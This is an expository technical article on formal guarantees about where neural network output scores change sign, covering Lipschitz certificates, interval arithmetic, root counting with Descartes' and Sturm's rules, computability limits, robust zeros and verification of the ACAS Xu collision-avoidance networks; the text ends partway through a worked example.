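# Formal guarantees about continuity and sign changes in neural network outputs

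## What continuity gives and what a certificate has to prove

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes one or more numbers from it. A score is one of those outputs before anyone applies a threshold to it or picks the largest. Many systems act only on the sign of a score. A mail filter, for example, may block a message when the score is positive and deliver it when the score is negative. A formal guarantee about sign changes is a mathematical proof of where a trained network's score passes from negative to positive, or where it cannot. Part of such a proof follows directly from the fact that scores are nearly always continuous functions of the input, but the rest takes computation, sometimes a great deal.

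### Continuous scores, discontinuous classes

In the simplest design, the feed-forward network, the input passes through a sequence of layers. Each layer first applies an affine map, which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and adds a constant. It then applies an activation function to every number that comes out. Three activations account for much of the literature:

- ReLU(x) = max(0, x)
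- sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which lies between 0 and 1
- tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)), which lies between −1 and 1

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with about the smallest possible network, max(0, 2x + 1), which applies an affine map and then a ReLU. Larger networks stack these two operations.

A function is continuous at x if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that all inputs within δ of x give outputs within ε of the output at x. Affine maps and the three activations are continuous (ReLU has a corner at zero, but no jump), and so is any composition of continuous functions. The score is therefore continuous whatever weights training produced, so its continuity doesn't need to be tested.

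A classifier computes one score per class and returns the index of the largest. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that this index jumps as the input crosses a decision boundary. With two classes, subtracting the second score from the first gives a single score F, whose sign gives the class and whose zero set (the inputs where F = 0) is the decision boundary. Two nearly identical images with scores of −0.001 and 0.001 therefore get different classes. For this reason, guarantees about classes rely on the margin, which is the distance of F from zero or, with several classes, the winning score minus the runner-up.

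### Two points for one claim, every point for the other

Bernard Bolzano first proved the intermediate value theorem in 1817. If a function f is continuous on the interval from a to b, and u lies between f(a) and f(b), then f(c) = u for some c in the interval. When u = 0, this means that a continuous function that is negative at one end and positive at the other must be zero somewhere between.

Networks usually have many inputs, but the theorem still applies along a line. If F is negative at input a and positive at input b, define g(t) = F(a + t(b − a)) for t between 0 and 1. This g is a continuous function of one variable with opposite signs at its two ends, so it has a zero, and F has a zero on the straight segment from a to b. Bisection will locate it: evaluate the midpoint, keep the half whose ends still have opposite signs, and repeat. Ten rounds shrink the segment by a factor of 1,024.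 (The theorem does need the real numbers, which have no gaps. Over the fractions alone, x² − 2 goes from −2 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 2 and is never zero, an early hint that proofs about real numbers do not carry over automatically to computer arithmetic.)

Proving that a continuous score changes sign in a region takes two evaluations of opposite sign, provided the region contains both points and an unbroken path between them. To prove that there is no sign change, a certificate has to cover every point in the region, because even a million positive samples could miss a narrow dip below zero. This matters in practice because, as Brau and colleagues write, perturbations too small to see on a display can flip the predicted class in a great many trained networks. Such perturbations rarely turn up by chance, so random sampling is a poor way to find them.

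The rules of the field's annual contest reflect the asymmetry. In 2026, a tool earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation must prove it, because the organisers can check its counterexample by running the network on it. They have no comparably easy way to check a claim that no counterexample exists.

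For a continuous score on a connected region, "no zero" is a stronger claim than "no sign change". A score with no zero there keeps one sign, by the intermediate value theorem, but a score can have zeros without changing sign. For example, the network max(0, 2x + 1) is never negative, yet it equals zero for every x ≤ −1/2. Most methods therefore aim to show that the score stays away from zero, and they have trouble when it touches zero exactly.

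### How far away the nearest zero must be

Continuity by itself gives no distances. The δ in the definition exists, but it may be absurdly small. What turns continuity into a usable guarantee is a limit on how fast the score can change. The Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest number L such that

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the inputs, here the ordinary straight-line one. For a differentiable function on a convex region this is simply the steepest slope, or more exactly the supremum of the length of the gradient, as Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, sets out. The constant is 1 for ReLU and for tanh. For sigmoid it is 1/4, not the 1 that Luo found in earlier literature.

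The basic certificate follows in two lines. Suppose the score at x is s, and let z be any input with F(z) = 0. Then

|s| = |F(x) − F(z)| ≤ L · ‖x − z‖, and so ‖x − z‖ ≥ |s| / L.

The output cannot be zero at any point closer to x than |s|/L. It cannot change sign there either, because the segment from x to a point of opposite sign would contain a zero.

For example, F(x) = tanh(2x) − 0.5 has L = 2 and a score of about 0.46 at x = 1, so no zero lies within 0.23 of that point. The actual zero is at about x = 0.27, which is 0.73 away. The certificate is correct but covers less than a third of the distance, because L is the steepest slope anywhere (here at x = 0) and the curve is almost flat around x = 1. Brau and colleagues describe the ideal case for a two-class score with L = 1, where |F(x)| is never more than the distance to the decision boundary and equals it only if the score grows at slope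 1 all the way. In *Spelunking the Deep*, a study of three-dimensional shapes whose surfaces are the zero sets of networks, Sharp and Jacobson (2022) note that dividing a smooth, bounded function by L gives a safe distance to the surface in the same way, though they doubt that this is always productive.

In practice, the hard part is finding L. An overestimate shrinks the radius but leaves the certificate valid, while an underestimate makes the certificate worthless. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a quick overestimate, but Brau and colleagues call it overly pessimistic in typical cases. The method fails for layers that have no finite constant. The slope of the standard attention layer in language models, for example, grows with the size of its input, so Luo classes it as only locally Lipschitz. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the margin, with an extra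 factor that depends on the distance measure.

### Enclosing a whole region

The Lipschitz argument starts at one point and works outwards. Interval arithmetic starts with the whole region. It replaces every number in a calculation by an interval that contains it and computes with the intervals:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

The subtraction rule gets its lower bound by subtracting the largest value, d, from the smallest, a, which gives the smallest possible difference. The multiplication rule uses the smallest and largest of the four products of endpoints as its bounds. For an activation that never decreases, such as the three above, applying the function to both endpoints gives the bounds. With these rules, one can start from a box of inputs (one interval per input) and compute bounds through an entire network.

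The result is an enclosure, an interval that provably contains every value of the score on the box. This works because if x lies in one interval and y in another, the result of an operation on x and y lies in the result of the same operation on the intervals. Daumas, Lester and Muñoz (2007) checked this fact in *Verified Real Number Calculations* with a proof assistant, a program that accepts only complete formal proofs. So if the enclosure lies entirely above zero, a single pass is enough to prove that the score is positive at all of the infinitely many points in the box.

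Enclosures can be much too wide. Take 2x − x for x in [−1, 1]. This is just x, so its true range is [−1, 1]. But 2x lies in [−2, 2], and [−2, 2] − [−1, 1] = [−3, 3], which is three times too wide. (Sharp and Jacobson use the same example but print [−1, 2], which is the answer for x in [0, 1].) The error arises because x occurs twice and interval arithmetic treats the occurrences as independent, as if one could be 1 while the other is −1. Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem. *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (Xu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) stresses that it depends on how the function is written. If we write the same function as x, the computed range is exact. Ramon Moore proved in 1966 that, in exact arithmetic, the computed range is always exact for a continuous function written with each variable occurring at most once. *Hybridization of interval methods and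 evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) restates this theorem. Networks are very far from meeting its condition, because every input feeds many neurons and later layers add and subtract the results. Sharp and Jacobson found plain interval arithmetic largely ineffective on their networks for this reason.

The usual remedy is to cut the region into smaller boxes. On a box of width w, the rules overestimate the range of 2x − x by exactly w at each end, so the error goes to zero as the boxes shrink. Xu and colleagues state more generally that the enclosure converges to the exact range as the box narrows to a point.

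For example, the score 2x − x + 1.8 on [−1, 1] simplifies to x + 1.8, so it never falls below 0.8. The first enclosure is [−1.2, 4.8], which contains zero, so it doesn't rule out a sign change. Splitting the region in half gives an enclosure of [0.8, 3.8] on [0, 1], which is entirely positive, and [−0.2, 2.8] on [−1, 0], which still contains zero. Splitting [−1, 0] again gives [0.3, 1.8] on [−1, −0.5] and [0.8, 2.3] on [−0.5, 0]. The enclosures on all three pieces are now positive, and the pieces cover the region, so the score has no sign change on it. Researchers call this kind of search branch and bound.

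Subdividing the input region takes little computation when there is only one input. With ten inputs, halving every side once makes 1,024 boxes, and image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs. A formula that avoids this problem is also unlikely to exist. *Real-number Computability from the Perspective of Computer Assisted Proofs in Analysis* (2017) notes that finding the tightest enclosure is NP-hard even for polynomials in several variables, which means no known method is fast on all of them.

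### Sound, complete, and still possibly wrong

A verifier is a program that receives a network, a region and a property, and returns "proved", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property. Interval arithmetic is sound because its enclosures leave no value out. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. A single interval pass is not complete. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network predictions, makes the general point that bounds may be too loose to prove a true property. Definitions of completeness vary a little. *FAME* requires that a complete verifier can certify every true property, while Brau and colleagues require a counterexample whenever the property fails.

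Whether completeness is possible depends on the functions inside the network. A polynomial model uses only additions and multiplications. A ReLU network is piecewise-linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides and is affine on each. Albarghouthi translates each ReLU into two conditional statements (if the input is positive, the output equals it; otherwise the output is 0), and the resulting formula has exactly the same behaviours as the network. Sigmoid and tanh are transcendental, meaning that no polynomial equation links their input to their output. For sigmoid, Albarghouthi covers the curve with rectangles. For an input between 0 and 1, for example, the formula allows any output between 0.5 and 0.73. Proofs from such a formula are valid, but an apparent counterexample may use an output that the real sigmoid never gives for that input. "Non-polynomial"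 therefore covers both the ReLU case, where exact methods exist, and the transcendental case, where it is not clear that an algorithm could settle every question. Non-polynomial activations are still useful because, as Albarghouthi notes, networks can approximate any continuous function with nearly any activation that is not a polynomial.

Brau and colleagues distinguish verification from certification. In verification, someone supplies an input and a distance ε, and the program determines whether the class stays the same within ε of that input. In certification, the program returns a distance within which the class stays the same, such as |s|/L. A complete verifier can also certify, by bisection on ε over a bounded set of inputs. Brau and colleagues call the distance itself a "certificate", but the word can also mean any computed result that proves a property for every input in a stated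 region, such as an enclosure that excludes zero.

Brau and colleagues state that a certificate establishes stability, not correctness, and that certifying correctness would require access to the true answer at the moment of prediction. If a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog by a wide margin, the certificate proves that it will also classify every sufficiently similar picture as a dog. Albarghouthi sees a more basic difficulty, which is that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, and this is why people train networks to do it. One can define narrower conditions, for instance that a robot's speed stays under a limit or that a score keeps its sign throughout a given box of inputs.

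## Small networks: proving that an output crosses zero, where, and how often

With one input and two hidden neurons, a network is small enough to check by hand whether its score crosses zero, where it does so, and how many times. Take

f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) − 0.2

on the interval from 0 to 2. The two tanh neurons have weights 2 and 1. The output layer subtracts the second neuron from the first and then subtracts a constant, the bias, of 0.2.

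At the ends of the interval, f(0) = −0.2 and f(2) ≈ −0.165. Both scores are negative, so the intermediate value theorem doesn't settle whether the score crosses zero between them. One more evaluation, f(0.5) ≈ +0.10, proves that it does so at least twice, once between 0 and 0.5 and once between 0.5 and 2. The score rises and then falls because the neuron with weight 2 climbs faster near x = 0, which increases the difference between the two neurons. Further out, both neurons level off near 1 and the difference shrinks.

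Finding a positive point takes some searching. The midpoint, x = 1, would also have worked, but its score is only about +0.0024. At x = 1.1 the score is negative again.

### Trapping a single zero

Since f(0.25) ≈ +0.017, there is a zero between 0 and 0.25. To show that there is only one, it helps to bound the slope. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², so

f′(x) = 2(1 − tanh²(2x)) − (1 − tanh²(x)).

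As x goes from 0 to 0.25, the first term falls from 2 to just above 1.572, and the second from 1 to just above 0.940. By interval subtraction, the slope lies between 1.572 − 1 = 0.572 and 2 − 0.940 = 1.060. This range is positive, so the curve cannot return to zero after crossing it, and the interval contains exactly one zero.

Bisection will locate it, but bisection uses only the sign of each score and ignores its size. The interval Newton test uses the slope as well. Let X be an interval with midpoint m, and let F′(X) be an enclosure of the slope on X that does not contain zero. By the mean value theorem, a zero z in X satisfies 0 = f(m) + s(z − m) for some slope s in F′(X). So z must lie in

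N(X) = m − f(m)/F′(X).

If N(X) and X do not overlap, X contains no zero. If N(X) lies inside X, then X contains exactly one zero, because a curve that starts at height f(m) and keeps to the allowed slopes must reach zero before the end of X. If the two overlap only partly, any zero is in the overlap, and one can repeat the step there.

For X = [0, 0.25], the midpoint score is f(0.125) ≈ −0.0794 and N(X) is about [0.1999, 0.2639]. This sticks out past 0.25, so the step does not prove by itself that a zero exists (the signs at the two ends already did that), but it cuts the search down to [0.1999, 0.25]. There the slope lies between 0.611 and 0.772, the midpoint score is about 0.0006, and the second step gives [0.2239, 0.2242], which is well inside. Bisection would need ten halvings to get that narrow. (A rigorous program also encloses f(m), since it cannot compute tanh exactly.)

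The same argument works between 1 and 1.25, where the score goes from positive to negative and the slope lies between −0.367 and −0.139, so there is exactly one zero. On [1.25, 2], a single interval evaluation gives an entirely negative enclosure. The remaining interval, [0.25, 1], has to be split into pieces because the score is barely above zero near x = 1, and the enclosures there only become positive once the pieces are narrower than about 0.017. With enough pieces, this proves that f has exactly two zeros on [0, 2], at about 0.224 and 1.009.

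A Lipschitz radius can be much smaller than the distance to the nearest zero. Adding the steepest slopes of the two neurons gives L = 2 + 1 = 3, so the basic certificate |s|/L rules out zeros within 0.165/3 ≈ 0.055 of x = 2. The nearest zero is about 0.99 away, 18 times as far. The radius is so small partly because the calculation adds slopes that cancel. The slope of f itself is never steeper than 1, which would give a radius of 0.165. The rest of the gap arises because the curve is flat around x = 2, as with tanh(2x) − 0.5 earlier. An interval calculation on [1, 3] alone bounds the slope by 0.42, which gives a radius of 0.39. In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) compute local slope bounds of this kind for whole networks, rounding lower ends down and upper ends up so that the result stays valid. They class their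 method as validated but not scalable, and see it as useful for checking faster methods.

### Counting every zero at once

Interval methods settle the count piece by piece on a bounded interval. For this network, algebra settles it for every real x. Put t = e^(2x), so that each real x corresponds to exactly one positive t. Then tanh(x) = (t − 1)/(t + 1) and tanh(2x) = (t² − 1)/(t² + 1), and clearing the fractions turns f(x) = 0 into

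t³ − 9t² + 11t + 1 = 0.

Descartes' rule of signs limits how many positive roots a polynomial can have by counting the sign changes between consecutive nonzero coefficients, taken in order of degree. The number of positive roots, counted with multiplicity, equals that count or is smaller by an even number. Here the signs are +, −, +, +, which gives two changes, so there are either two positive roots or none. The positive score at x = 0.5 rules out having none, so f has exactly two zeros on the real line, and there is no need to check beyond x = 2.

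To count the roots above a value a, one can apply the rule to the shifted polynomial p(t + a). *Gauss's proof of Descartes's rule of signs* (2022) combines two such shifts to count the roots between two values. The result can again differ from the true count by an even number.

Sturm's theorem removes that uncertainty. Start with a polynomial p and its derivative, divide the first by the second, and write down the remainder with its sign reversed. Keep dividing each polynomial in the list by the one after it in the same way until the remainder is zero. The number of distinct roots between a and b is then the number of sign changes in the list at a, minus the number at b, provided neither a nor b is itself a root. For the cubic above, the list (after dropping positive factors) is

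- t³ − 9t² + 11t + 1
- 3t² − 18t + 11
- 8t − 9
- a positive constant.

At t = 0 the signs are +, +, −, +, which change twice. For very large t they are all positive, so there are no changes. The difference is 2, so there are exactly two positive roots. This time the proof doesn't depend on happening to evaluate the output at 0.5. At t = 4, which is x ≈ 0.69, the signs are −, −, +, +, which change once, so one positive root lies on each side of t = 4.

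The substitution gave a polynomial because the weights, 2 and 1, are whole numbers. With weights √5 and 1 the same algebra gives

1 + 11t − 9t^√5 + t^(1+√5) = 0.

The coefficients are the same as before, but two of the exponents are no longer integers. Descartes' bound still holds, and Anari (2026) proves it for any real exponents in *Gårding's Theorem for Posynomials*. The proof is by induction on the number of terms. Dividing by the lowest power of t turns the first term into a constant, and differentiating removes it. By Rolle's theorem, the derivative has a zero between any two zeros of the function, so the function has at most one more zero than its derivative. The proof also shows that this extra zero is possible only if the first two coefficients have opposite signs. So the modified network also has at most two zeros, and since its score is about +0.14 at x = 0.5 and takes negative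 values on both sides, it has exactly two.

Because t = e^(2x), this is a rule about sums of exponentials. For a network with one input and one hidden layer of k tanh neurons, clearing the fractions leaves at most 2^k exponential terms, so the score has at most 2^k − 1 zeros, however large the weights are, unless it is zero everywhere. A tanh inside another tanh does not reduce to such a sum, so the argument works only for networks with one hidden layer.

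The rule also fails for sine activations, because it requires real exponents. Sine is a sum of exponentials too, but its exponents are imaginary: sin z = (e^(iz) − e^(−iz))/2i, a standard example in *Generalization of Pólya's zero distribution theory for exponential polynomials* (2019). A single neuron sin(x) has infinitely many zeros, one at every multiple of π. On a bounded interval the count is finite, but the number of neurons alone doesn't limit it, because it also depends on the weight. For example, sin(100x) has 64 zeros on [0, 2].

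### Straight pieces along a line

Along any line through a ReLU network's input space, the output consists of finitely many straight pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, show how to find all of them exactly. A ReLU switches on or off where its input passes through zero. If that input changes linearly from q at the start of a segment to r at the end, and q and r have opposite signs, the switch happens at a fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along.

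Their example is a toy loan network that takes a person's age and income (in thousands). The segment runs from a person aged 20 with an income of 30 to the same person aged 30 with an income of 50. The input to the first ReLU goes from −1 to 2, so it switches on a third of the way along. The input to the second goes from 4 to −2, so it switches off two thirds of the way along. These two switches split the segment into three pieces. In a deeper network, the same calculation then runs within each piece for the next layer.

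With l ReLU layers of d neurons each, the number of linear pieces along a line is at most of order d^l. In practice, most neurons stay either active or inactive along a given segment, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that computing the pieces often takes seconds on networks with over 60,000 neurons. In a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, they found a stretch of "strong left" advice that the samples in their comparison had missed, inside a "weak left" region.

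Once the pieces are known, counting zeros is simple, because the scores at the two ends of a piece determine all the scores in between. For example, we can replace tanh in f with "hard tanh", which equals x between −1 and 1 and stays at −1 below that range and at 1 above it. The switches on [0, 2] are then at 0.5 and 1, and the scores at 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 are −0.2, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.2. The zeros are at exactly 0.2 in the first piece and 0.8 in the second, and the third piece has none.

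Sotoudeh and Thakur extended the method to two-dimensional slices of the input space in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019). Within each piece of such a slice, the decision boundary between two classes is a single straight line. The resulting tool is SyReNN, which Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) describe in *SyReNN*. Its running time is exponential in the worst case, though they did not meet that case in their experiments. Their introductory example is

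ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

on [−1, 2], with pieces [−1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, 2]. Its scores at the ends of those pieces are −1, 0, −1 and −1. So this little network climbs to zero at x = 0 and falls away again. It has a zero but no sign change.

### Touching zero without crossing it

Exact fractions make such a tie easy to detect in a small ReLU network. With tanh it is harder. Let the bias in the running example vary:

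f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) − b.

Changing b slides the curve up or down without altering its shape. The top of the hump is at x ≈ 0.531, where tanh(2x) − tanh(x) ≈ 0.300283. If b is positive and below this value, the curve has two zeros. If b equals it, the curve touches zero at one point without crossing. If b is larger, there are no zeros. (At b = 0 the only zero is x = 0.)

| Bias b | Highest score | Zeros |
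|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.1003 | 0.224 and 1.009 |
| 0.3 | +0.00028 | 0.512 and 0.549 |
| 0.300283 | +0.0000001 | two, about 0.0007 apart |
| 0.300284 | −0.0000009 | none |

A sign test accurate to one millionth cannot distinguish the last two rows. More digits would separate them, but at any fixed accuracy the test still cannot distinguish some biases just below the critical one from some just above it. At the critical bias, every enclosure of the highest score contains zero, however narrow. A program that keeps adding digits until the sign is clear will therefore stop for every bias except the critical one.

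Algebra can settle this case, but only because the problem reduces to a polynomial, a cubic in t. For positive b, the cubic has a repeated positive root exactly when b⁴ + 11b² = 1. The solution is irrational, so no bias that a computer stores as a finite string of digits can equal it. Comparing b⁴ + 11b² with 1 in exact fractions shows which side of the solution a stored bias is on.

Computable analysis studies programs that receive real numbers as streams of better and better approximations. No such program can decide whether two real numbers are equal. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024) therefore concludes that decidability is not a practical notion on the real numbers, and suggests notions that allow a small error.

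Finding a zero can also be impossible, even when a sign change guarantees that one exists. For example, a curve might rise from −1, run flat at height c from x = 1/3 to x = 2/3, and then rise to 1. Its only zero is to the left of the flat part if c is slightly positive, and to the right if c is slightly negative. A program that reads c digit by digit must at some point commit to the first digits of its answer. If every digit it has read by then is zero, the remaining digits can still make that answer wrong, whatever it is. *Effective Choice and Boundedness Principles in Computable Analysis* (2009) gives a version of this argument that covers every possible program. According to *Probabilistic Computability and Choice* (2013), no Las Vegas algorithm (a randomised algorithm that never returns a wrong answer) can find the zero either.

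Finding an exact zero is difficult when the function is zero along a whole stretch of the interval. If the function changes sign on the interval and has exactly one zero there, a program can find it by trisection. The program computes the scores at two interior points in parallel, to more and more digits. At most one of them can be zero, so the program eventually determines the sign of the other and discards the part of the interval that cannot contain the zero. *Extracting efficient exact real number computation from proofs in constructive type theory* (2022) derives a program from a formal proof of this case, with intervals no wider than (2/3)^i after i steps. *Effective Choice and Boundedness Principles* notes that trisection also works with many zeros, as long as they do not fill any stretch of the line. A tanh network with one input meets this condition unless its score is constant,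 because its zeros are isolated. If an approximate answer is enough, *(Seemingly) Impossible Theorems in Constructive Mathematics* (2019) confirms that one can always find a point where the score is within a given ε of zero.

None of this helps with the touching curve, whose ends are both negative. *Finite choice, convex choice and finding roots* (Le Roux and Pauly, 2013) shows that if a continuous function is nonzero at both ends and has at most n local minima, a program can compute 3^n numbers that include all its zeros. For the running example, with its sign flipped so that the hump becomes a dip, two numbers are enough. The program trims the interval from both sides for as long as it can prove that the score has not reached zero, while searching for a point of opposite sign. If it finds one, it splits the interval there and computes one zero on each side. If the curve only touches zero,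 both numbers converge to the touching point. They also converge to a single point if the curve just misses zero. The program cannot determine which happened, and although it can list the candidates, it cannot reliably pick out a true zero.

### Several outputs at once

Some questions concern whether two or more scores are zero at the same input. With three classes, for example, an exact three-way tie is a point where two differences between scores are both zero. Two functions can each change sign without ever being zero at the same point. On the square where x and y run from −1 to 1, for instance, x and x − 0.5 both change sign, but x is zero only where x = 0 and x − 0.5 is zero only where x = 0.5.

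The Poincaré–Miranda theorem gives a sufficient condition. Let F₁, …, Fₙ be continuous functions on a box with n inputs. Suppose that for every i, Fᵢ is negative or zero on the whole face where the i-th input is smallest, and positive or zero on the whole opposite face. Then there is a point in the box at which all n functions are zero. With n = 1 this is the intermediate value theorem. Take a two-input network built from the running example, again with b = 0.2:

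- F₁(x, y) = f(x) + 0.01 tanh(y)
- F₂(x, y) = f(y) − 0.01 tanh(x)

on the square from 0 to 0.25. The extra terms are smaller than 0.003 there, while f is −0.2 at 0 and about 0.017 at 0.25. So F₁ is negative on the left edge and positive on the right, F₂ is negative on the bottom edge and positive on the top, and the two scores have a common zero. Unlike the one-input case, two evaluations no longer suffice. Each condition is about every point of a face, so existence now needs enclosures too.

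The topological degree can detect zeros that this condition misses. For two scores, the degree is the net number of full turns the arrow (F₁, F₂) makes as a point moves once around the edge of the square, provided the arrow never has length zero there. If the degree isn't zero, the two scores have a common zero inside the square. If they had none, the loop could be shrunk gradually to a point without the arrow ever vanishing, so the number of turns could not change. But at a single point the arrow doesn't turn, so the degree would have to be 0. In the example above, the arrow makes one turn. For the pair (x² − y², 2xy) on the square from −1 to 1, it makes two, although Poincaré–Miranda doesn't apply because neither function has opposite signs on a pair of opposite edges.

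A degree of zero does not show whether the output has a zero. The running example is negative at both ends of [0, 2], so its degree there is 0, but it has two zeros in that interval.

### Zeros that survive small changes

The two zeros at b = 0.2 survive moderate changes to the network, while the touching zero vanishes if the curve drops by any amount. Franek and Krčál (2014), in *Robust Satisfiability of Systems of Equations*, define an α-perturbation of f as a continuous function that differs from f by at most α at every point of the region. The robustness of f is the largest α for which every α-perturbation has a zero. For b = 0.2 on [0, 2], the robustness is about 0.1003, the height of the hump. Lowering the curve by more than that removes both zeros, and no smaller continuous change can remove both. At the critical bias, where the curve only touches zero, the robustness is 0.

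Robustness is a property of the whole set of zeros, and individual zeros may lack it. *Satisfiability of Non-Linear Transcendental Arithmetic as a Certificate Search Problem* (2023) gives a function with zeros at 0 and 1. Subtracting any small δ removes the zero near 0, but every small perturbation leaves a zero near 0 or 1.

To test whether the robustness is at least α, Franek and Krčál look only at the part of the region where |f| ≤ α. For the running example with α = 0.05, this part consists of two short intervals, one around each zero. On each interval, f is −0.05 at one end and +0.05 at the other, and any continuous function connecting these values must pass through zero, so at least one zero survives. With α = 0.11, which is higher than the hump, there is just one interval, and f is −0.11 at both ends. The constant function −0.11 connects these values, which gives a perturbation with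 no zeros.

With n scores, the same test asks whether the values of f on the set where its size is exactly α extend continuously over the set where its size is at most α, without ever being zero. Topologists call this an extension problem, and algorithms for it exist only in some dimensions. Franek and Krčál work with piecewise-linear functions that have rational values at the corners of their pieces, which fits ReLU networks with rational weights on a bounded region. Write m for the dimension of the region. Their results are as follows:

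- If m is smaller than n, no zero is ever robust, because an arbitrarily small change removes it.
- If m equals n, the degree gives a complete test, provided one applies it to the part of the region where the size of f is at most α.
- If n is 1 or 2, or if m ≤ 2n − 3, an algorithm decides the question, in polynomial time for each fixed n.
- If n is even, an algorithm exists for every m, but outside the previous case it comes with no bound on its running time.
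- If n is odd and at least 3, and m ≥ 2n − 2, no algorithm can exist.

The problem is decidable for a single score (n = 1), however many inputs there are. On a connected region, the score has an α-robust zero exactly when it is at least α at some point and at most −α at another. In the decidable cases the robustness can also be computed, because it always equals the smallest size of f on one of the finitely many pieces, edges or corners. For the hard-tanh network the candidates are 0, 0.2 and 0.3, and the robustness is 0.2, since raising the curve by more than that lifts all of it above zero.

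The smallest impossible case has three scores on a four-dimensional region. In this case, no algorithm can always give a correct answer of either "the robustness is above 0" or "the robustness is below 1", although both are true for many functions. The same holds for systems of polynomial equations, which Franek and Krčál find surprising because it is decidable whether such a system has a zero. Their proof uses regions with complicated shapes. For boxes, the usual setting in network verification, they proved that the problem is undecidable if the system may also contain inequalities, but left the question open for equations alone.

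## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks: proving that an output never changes sign

An algorithm can always decide whether a single score from a ReLU network with rational weights changes sign on a box, but in practice its running time matters. Since 2017, researchers have measured running times on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total, and five outputs. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles that describe its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right", and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The system uses a separate network for each combination of the previous advice (five options)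 and the time until the aircraft are at the same height (nine values).

One of the safety properties concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In that situation the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The situation is a box, with one interval for each input. The property holds if

F(x) = (score of "clear of conflict") − (lowest of the other four scores)

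is positive at every x in the box. The minimum of two numbers is min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), so F is itself the output of a slightly larger ReLU network. Some properties demand a particular piece of advice, such as "strong right" for a nearby intruder that approaches from the left. These become four differences that must all stay positive. If F is positive at one tested input, the property holds exactly when F has no zero in the box.

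### Finitely many cases, but a great many

Each flat-sided region on which F is affine corresponds to one pattern of neurons being on (passing their input through) or off (outputting 0). A computer can quickly find the lowest value of F on such a region by solving a linear program. Doing this for every pattern would settle the property, but there are 2^300 patterns (about 2 × 10^90), which is too many to check one by one.

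Most of these patterns never occur. Fifty neurons have about 10^15 patterns, but with five inputs, a first layer of that size can cut the box into at most 2,369,936 regions. But each later layer can cut every region again, so listing the pieces one by one, as Sotoudeh and Thakur do along a line, soon becomes impractical.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer. Here the proof is an activation pattern, because a linear program can quickly check whether any input with that pattern violates the property. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast method for any one of them would solve all the others quickly too, and nobody has found one.

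To show that a problem is NP-complete, one translates a known NP-complete problem into it. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Give the network one input per variable, between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and build a score from these parts:

- For each clause, add ReLU(1 − the sum of its three terms), where a negated variable x counts as 1 − x. For the clause above this is ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). On inputs of 0 and 1, it equals 1 if x₂ is true and the other two are false, which is the only way to break the clause, and 0 otherwise.
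- For each variable, add x − ReLU(2x − 1). This is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1.
- Subtract 1/2 from the total.

At a satisfying assignment every part is zero, so the score is −1/2. Suppose no satisfying assignment exists. Take any input, round each coordinate to 0 or 1, and let D be the total distance moved. The rounded point breaks some clause, and at the original input the three terms of that clause add up to at most D (if its variables are all different). That clause's neuron therefore outputs at least 1 − D, and the distances add D, so the score is at least 1/2. For any formula, the score is positive at the centre of the box, where every input is 1/2. The score therefore changes sign exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the problem is this hard even with one hidden layer.

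NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a good search can skip most on/off patterns. Katz and colleagues built their search program, Reluplex, on the simplex method for linear programs, which repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex uses two variables for each neuron, its input and its output, and at first treats them as unrelated. Once simplex has found values that satisfy all the linear constraints, Reluplex looks for a neuron whose output is not max(0, input), changes one of the two values and uses simplex to repair the rest. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, only if the same neuron keeps needing repair, so many neurons never need a split.

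Ladner and colleagues note that the original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In their 2026 results, the tool PyRAT proved each of the first 46 instances in under three seconds. Hardware accounts for some of the difference, but the methods have also changed.

### One example under each method

The following score is simple enough to check by hand:

f(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − x on [−1, 1].

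The term −x passes through a skip connection, which carries a value past a layer unchanged. The score is 0.5 for x ≥ 0 and 0.5 − x for x < 0, so its true range is [0.5, 1.5].

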